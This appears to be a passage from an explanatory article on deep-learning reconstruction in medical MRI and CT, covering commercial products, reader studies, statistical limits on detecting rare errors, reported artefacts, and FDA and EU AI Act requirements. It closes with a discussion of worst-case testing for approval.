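Hospitals already use learned reconstruction every day. UCLA Radiology, for example, uses Siemens's Deep Resolve software to speed up MRI scans at its clinics (UCLA Radiology, 2025). Most published studies of such products involve a few dozen to a few hundred patients, which is enough to show that typical images are good but too few to rule out rare serious errors.

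### What the products do

Many commercial networks reduce noise or sharpen images, an easier task than filling large gaps in k-space, as the MRI networks in the 2020 stability tests had to do. In Siemens Healthineers' Deep Resolve family, Boost and Gain reduce noise and Sharp raises the resolution, according to Behl's article for the manufacturer, *Deep Resolve*. The *Deep Resolve Boost* product page describes a network that produces images from raw data, with a choice of three denoising strengths, and advertises a complete knee examination in two minutes. GE HealthCare also presents deep learning as a way to reduce noise and sharpen images. In CT, Imaging Technology News (2026) describes True Definition DL, which sharpens images of bone and lung.

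These differences affect the risk. If parallel imaging has already filled the gaps in k-space, a denoising network has little or no kernel to fill, and the main danger is that it removes faint detail along with the noise. Sharpening software supplies fine detail that the scanner recorded weakly or not at all, so it is more likely to add false detail. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "raw data to image" how much of k-space the network fills in.

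Haller (2025) notes in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that hospitals can combine deep learning reconstruction networks with parallel imaging and compressed sensing, which adds complexity. A good result for one product at one setting is therefore weak evidence of how well another product or setting will perform.

### What reader studies have found

In a reader study, radiologists examine images from two methods and record quality scores, diagnoses or both. One of the larger studies, by Altmann and colleagues, compared conventional brain MRI with learned reconstruction of scans acquired about four times faster. It included 211 patients, 79 with a confirmed stroke. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the two were interchangeable on most quality measures, and that the fast images scored higher for overall quality and diagnostic confidence.

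Studies of other body parts have also been mostly favourable. Smekens, Beirinckx and colleagues, in *Deep Learning–Enhanced Accelerated 2D TSE and 3D Superresolution Dixon TSE*, found that a fourfold accelerated knee protocol performed about as well as the standard one, although 3D images built from sixfold accelerated scans still had artefacts. *Optimizing Image Quality with High-Resolution, Deep-Learning-Based Diffusion-Weighted Imaging in Breast Cancer Patients* compared two scans of each of 38 patients. The deep-learning scan took 22 per cent less time, and readers were more confident in their diagnoses when using it, though one reader saw more artefacts.

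Faster scanning sometimes lowers image quality. Oscanoa, Middione and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, describe a clinical study in which an unrolled network cut the average heart scan from 3.0 to 0.9 minutes, but its images scored half a point lower on a five-point scale. Another network produced 3D images of the beating heart from a single breath-hold of under 10 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for the standard scan, and the two methods' measurements of heart function agreed well. This agreement is useful evidence that the network can measure how much blood the heart pumps, but not that it can reveal a small lesion.

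Some of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Bash, Wang and colleagues ran a prospective study at several centres to test software from Subtle Medical, which employed five of the nine researchers. The software enhanced brain scans accelerated by 60 per cent. Readers preferred the enhanced images to the longer standard scans, and measurements of brain volume stayed accurate.

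These studies recorded new, faster scans, which is more realistic than deleting data from a full scan afterwards. Oscanoa and colleagues warn that simulating raw data from finished images has produced over-optimistic results, because such images lack the phase and coil information that a real scanner records. Recording a second scan has drawbacks too, because the patient may move between the two scans and the settings usually differ.

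Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, avoided this problem by reconstructing the same scans of 47 patients using deep learning with and without super-resolution. Three readers then looked for tumours that had spread to the brain. Adding super-resolution improved both image quality and tumour detection. But because both reconstructions used deep learning, the study cannot establish whether either was better than a conventional one.

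A CT study of liver tumours was less reassuring, and *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a warning. Three radiologists rated the quality of learned reconstructions of low-dose scans higher than that of conventional images at the standard dose (an average of 3.6 versus 3.4 out of 5), but they found only 136 of 161 tumours in the learned images, compared with 159 in the conventional ones. The lower dose may explain some or all of the loss, because the study changed the dose and the reconstruction together.

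Most research on new methods does not involve radiologists. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies and found that only 18 (6.8 per cent) reported both an image score and a reader assessment of the same data. The true share may be higher, because they took this information from titles, abstracts and index terms. They linked 39 per cent of studies on generative methods to hallucination, but only 11.3 per cent of studies on these methods used readers.

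### How many patients would reveal a rare error?

Two methods can have the same diagnostic performance and still lead to errors in different patients. Suppose radiologists find 90 of 100 lesions in conventional images. A network removes noise, which reveals 5 of the 10 lesions they missed, but it also erases 5 that they would have found, so the total is still 90. Only a patient-by-patient comparison would reveal the 5 erased lesions.

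Studies that test for equivalence can also miss rare errors. If a study accepts any difference of up to 5 percentage points, a network that causes a serious error in one patient in 200 will usually pass, because these errors lower performance by only half a point.

The number of patients limits what even a perfect result can prove. If a serious error occurs with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

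(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. If there are no errors in n cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

| Cases | Upper limit with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
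| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

The rate at which readers miss a disease can be estimated only from patients who have it. Even if the readers in the study by Altmann and colleagues had missed none of the 79 strokes in the fast images, the miss rate could still be as high as 3.8 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 strokes, again with none missed. That would mean studying 8,000 patients if strokes were as common as in that study, or 300,000 patients for a disease that affects one in 100.

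*Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* examined how accelerated scans affect the search for remaining tumour after brain surgery, where a missed remnant could change the treatment. It included 33 patients, so even with no errors, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the error rate would be about 9 per cent. Counting slices or sequences instead of patients makes a study look larger than it is, because images of the same patient tend to share the same problems.

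Automatic image scores can cover far more scans, but small lesions barely affect them. Mai and colleagues calculate that erasing a 100 mm³ lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain, lowers the PSNR of the whole scan by about 0.03 dB, which corresponds to a 0.7 per cent rise in the mean squared error. Noordman and colleagues cite a study in which structural similarity did not differ significantly between images with and without lesions.

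Radiologists' judgments are also an imperfect standard. Mai and colleagues report that the readers in the 2020 fastMRI challenge agreed only weakly, with concordance values of 0.457 and 0.386, where 1 means identical rankings.

### New artefacts with Deep Resolve Boost

*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) compared accelerated brain scans using Deep Resolve Boost with standard scans. According to the results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, the fast images had good or fair quality in 94.5 per cent of cases, and in 95.7 per cent of sequences the quality was at least as good as in the standard scan. However, 84.8 per cent of the fast sequences contained new artefacts, and in 27.3 per cent the artefacts were more pronounced. Some structures were also harder to see, including the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum.

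If the quality and new-artefact percentages refer to the same images, at least 79 per cent of the images were rated good or fair but contained a new artefact. An overall quality rating is therefore a poor safeguard against local errors. However, an artefact is not necessarily false anatomy, and the 84.8 per cent is not a rate of wrong diagnoses. This study is also the source of the two patients' brain scans mentioned earlier, in which marks resembling disease turned out to be false.

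The comparison changed both the scan and the reconstruction, so it cannot separate their effects. The faster scan probably contributed. Siemens Healthineers warns in a guide to Deep Resolve that stronger parallel imaging amplifies noise and moves known artefacts to new places. For example, tissue outside the field of view can fold into the image at a different position, and pulsing blood vessels can leave marks where a radiologist doesn't expect them. Removing the noise then makes these artefacts easier to see. An artefact can therefore be new in the fast image even though the network did not create it.

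The location of many of the artefacts fits this explanation. They were common in the brainstem and deep grey matter, which are far from the receiving coils, where parallel imaging usually amplifies noise most. But Siemens has an interest in blaming the scan, and its guide gives no figures for how often this happens.

In a case report from Bern, *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated MRI*, Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024) scanned the hip of a 30-year-old man twice. The conventional image showed a healthy joint. The image made with Deep Resolve Boost falsely showed cartilage coming away from the bone and a wider cartilage defect.

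The faster hip scan took 2:03 minutes instead of 3:03, had a higher resolution and did not average repeated measurements. The shorter time alone would lower the signal-to-noise ratio by about 18 per cent, because the ratio grows roughly with the square root of the scan time. Higher resolution lowers it further, since each pixel covers less tissue. The network therefore reconstructed its images from noisier data than the conventional method did.

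Other studies of the software also change several variables at once. In *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans*, the conventional scan used twofold parallel imaging and the Deep Resolve Boost scan used fourfold.

Researchers could separate the causes by also reconstructing the fast scan's raw data without the network. A mark that appears in both images comes from the scan, and one that appears only in the network's image comes from the network. Delfino and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a fastMRI brain image with a simulated lesion. Both a conventional method and a U-Net showed the lesion at fourfold acceleration but lost it at eightfold.

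In that example, the faster scan lost the information needed to show the lesion. The conventional eightfold image was so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the U-Net's image looked good enough for a diagnosis. It even had a lower error than the conventional fourfold image, which still showed the lesion. Hospitals buy these networks to scan faster, so it matters little to patients whether the scan or the network is to blame.

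### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

Delfino and colleagues, who work at the FDA but write in their own names, describe how it reviews such products. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. It puts most imaging devices in the middle of its three risk classes. To sell one, a manufacturer usually files a 510(k) notification showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must be as safe and effective as the older one for its stated use.

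A device's stated use is often very broad. For one GE scanner, the use stated in the 2025 clearance summary covers images of "the structures and/or functions of the entire body". For a device with such a general use, manufacturers typically submit laboratory measurements and overall assessments of image quality. FDA guidance for MRI, nuclear medicine, ultrasound and solid-state X-ray devices also asks for sample clinical images. Manufacturers generally do not have to show how well radiologists can find a particular disease in the images, but if they want to advertise the device for a specific task, they must supply data on that task.

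Delfino and colleagues defend this approach on practical grounds. Radiologists use a general scanner for a huge number of purposes, and US regulators are supposed to ask for the least burdensome evidence that is sufficient. But they stress that nobody should assume a cleared device is suitable for every clinical task. They mention no search for worst-case disturbances and no minimum number of patients.

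After clearance, manufacturers must monitor and report adverse events, and recall products that fail to meet requirements. The FDA can also order further studies in some cases. This system works best for failures that people notice. If a network erases a tumour and the resulting image looks normal, the hospital may never find out, or may discover the tumour a year later with no reason to suspect the software.

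Delfino and colleagues also write that the instabilities of neural networks are intrinsic and that no choice of architecture or additional training data can eliminate them. This claim is stronger than the mathematics supports, since FIRENETs are neural networks with a proven stability guarantee. They have better support for their point that AI cannot by itself add information about the individual patient to an image.

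### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets robustness requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings.

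The article also requires protection, "where appropriate", against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. This requirement is part of a security rule about outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. It does not limit how much a reconstruction may change when the measurements change slightly, and it does not require a worst-case search. A manufacturer could use such a search as evidence of robustness, but the Act leaves the choice of tests to technical standards and to the assessment of each product.

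These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and education. In the meantime, the EU's existing medical device rules still apply to reconstruction software.

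### Should approval depend on a worst-case test?

Clinical studies can miss rare failures, which is a good argument for making worst-case tests a condition of approval. A study of 200 patients will usually miss a failure that affects one patient in 1,000, but a hospital group that scans 100,000 patients a year would see about 100 such failures. Worst-case tests use a computer search, so they need no patients and can be repeated whenever the manufacturer updates the network. If a test finds that a disturbance no stronger than ordinary scanner noise can make a torn ligament look intact, the manufacturer and the regulator learn about a real weakness before anyone is harmed.

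The main objection is that the search does not measure risk, because a harmful disturbance can be so unlikely that it never occurs in practice, as the earlier calculations showed. A strict pass mark might also rule out methods that hospitals have long relied on, such as CG-SENSE and GRAPPA, which failed in the attack by Zhang and colleagues. A network could also pass by smoothing away every faint detail.

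A regulator could avoid a fixed pass mark by testing the new device and the older one with adversarial noise of the same maximum size. This would fit US clearance, which already compares the two. But the result would depend on how well the search finds harmful noise for each device, and a manufacturer could make its product look safer by designing a network that is hard to attack rather than one that is stable.

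Large clinical studies include the noise, movement and equipment faults of real scans, and they can measure what matters to patients and doctors, such as whether radiologists reach the right diagnosis. Antun and colleagues called for large statistical tests to find out how often networks fail. These studies are expensive, especially for rare diseases, and their results may no longer hold after a software update or a change of scanner. They also need a reliable way to find out what was really in the patient, often a second scan.

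Neither kind of test is enough by itself, and a worst-case search does not test for details that a stable network invents or erases. A manufacturer could test for these by adding lesions of known size and contrast to the raw data and measuring how often they survive reconstruction.

Mai and colleagues favour this kind of task-based testing, and they point out that it can be done without radiologists by using a model observer, a program that calculates how detectable a specified lesion is in a set of images. Researchers in other areas of medical imaging have used model observers to choose radiation doses and scan settings, but none of the 263 studies in the review used one. One reason is that the program needs a precise description of the lesion and of the normal variation around it, which is hard to give when the network supplies part of the image.

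Mai and colleagues found no named public dataset that covers acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. Existing collections have either raw k-space data or expert markings of strokes, but not both, so researchers can't easily test whether a reconstruction preserves a real stroke.

On present evidence, it would make sense for regulators to require manufacturers to publish worst-case results, without setting a pass mark, and to base approval mainly on lesion tests and clinical studies. They could then demand a larger study if the search for worst cases found a realistic-looking failure at ordinary noise levels.

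### Scientific images

No regulator checks images from research microscopes or telescopes before scientists publish findings based on them. The researchers themselves, journal reviewers and other laboratories that try to repeat the work do the checking. Iagaru and colleagues leave it to experts in each field to decide how large a false detail must be before it causes a problem. A biologist can tolerate small errors in the texture of cells when counting them, but not when reporting a new structure inside them.

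Scientists have an advantage over hospitals because they can often measure the same specimen again, for longer or with a different instrument. Before reporting a new structure from a learned reconstruction, they can check whether it also appears in images made without the network. An astronomer who observes a brief event may be unable to measure it again, so the original measurements need to be available for others to reconstruct with different methods.
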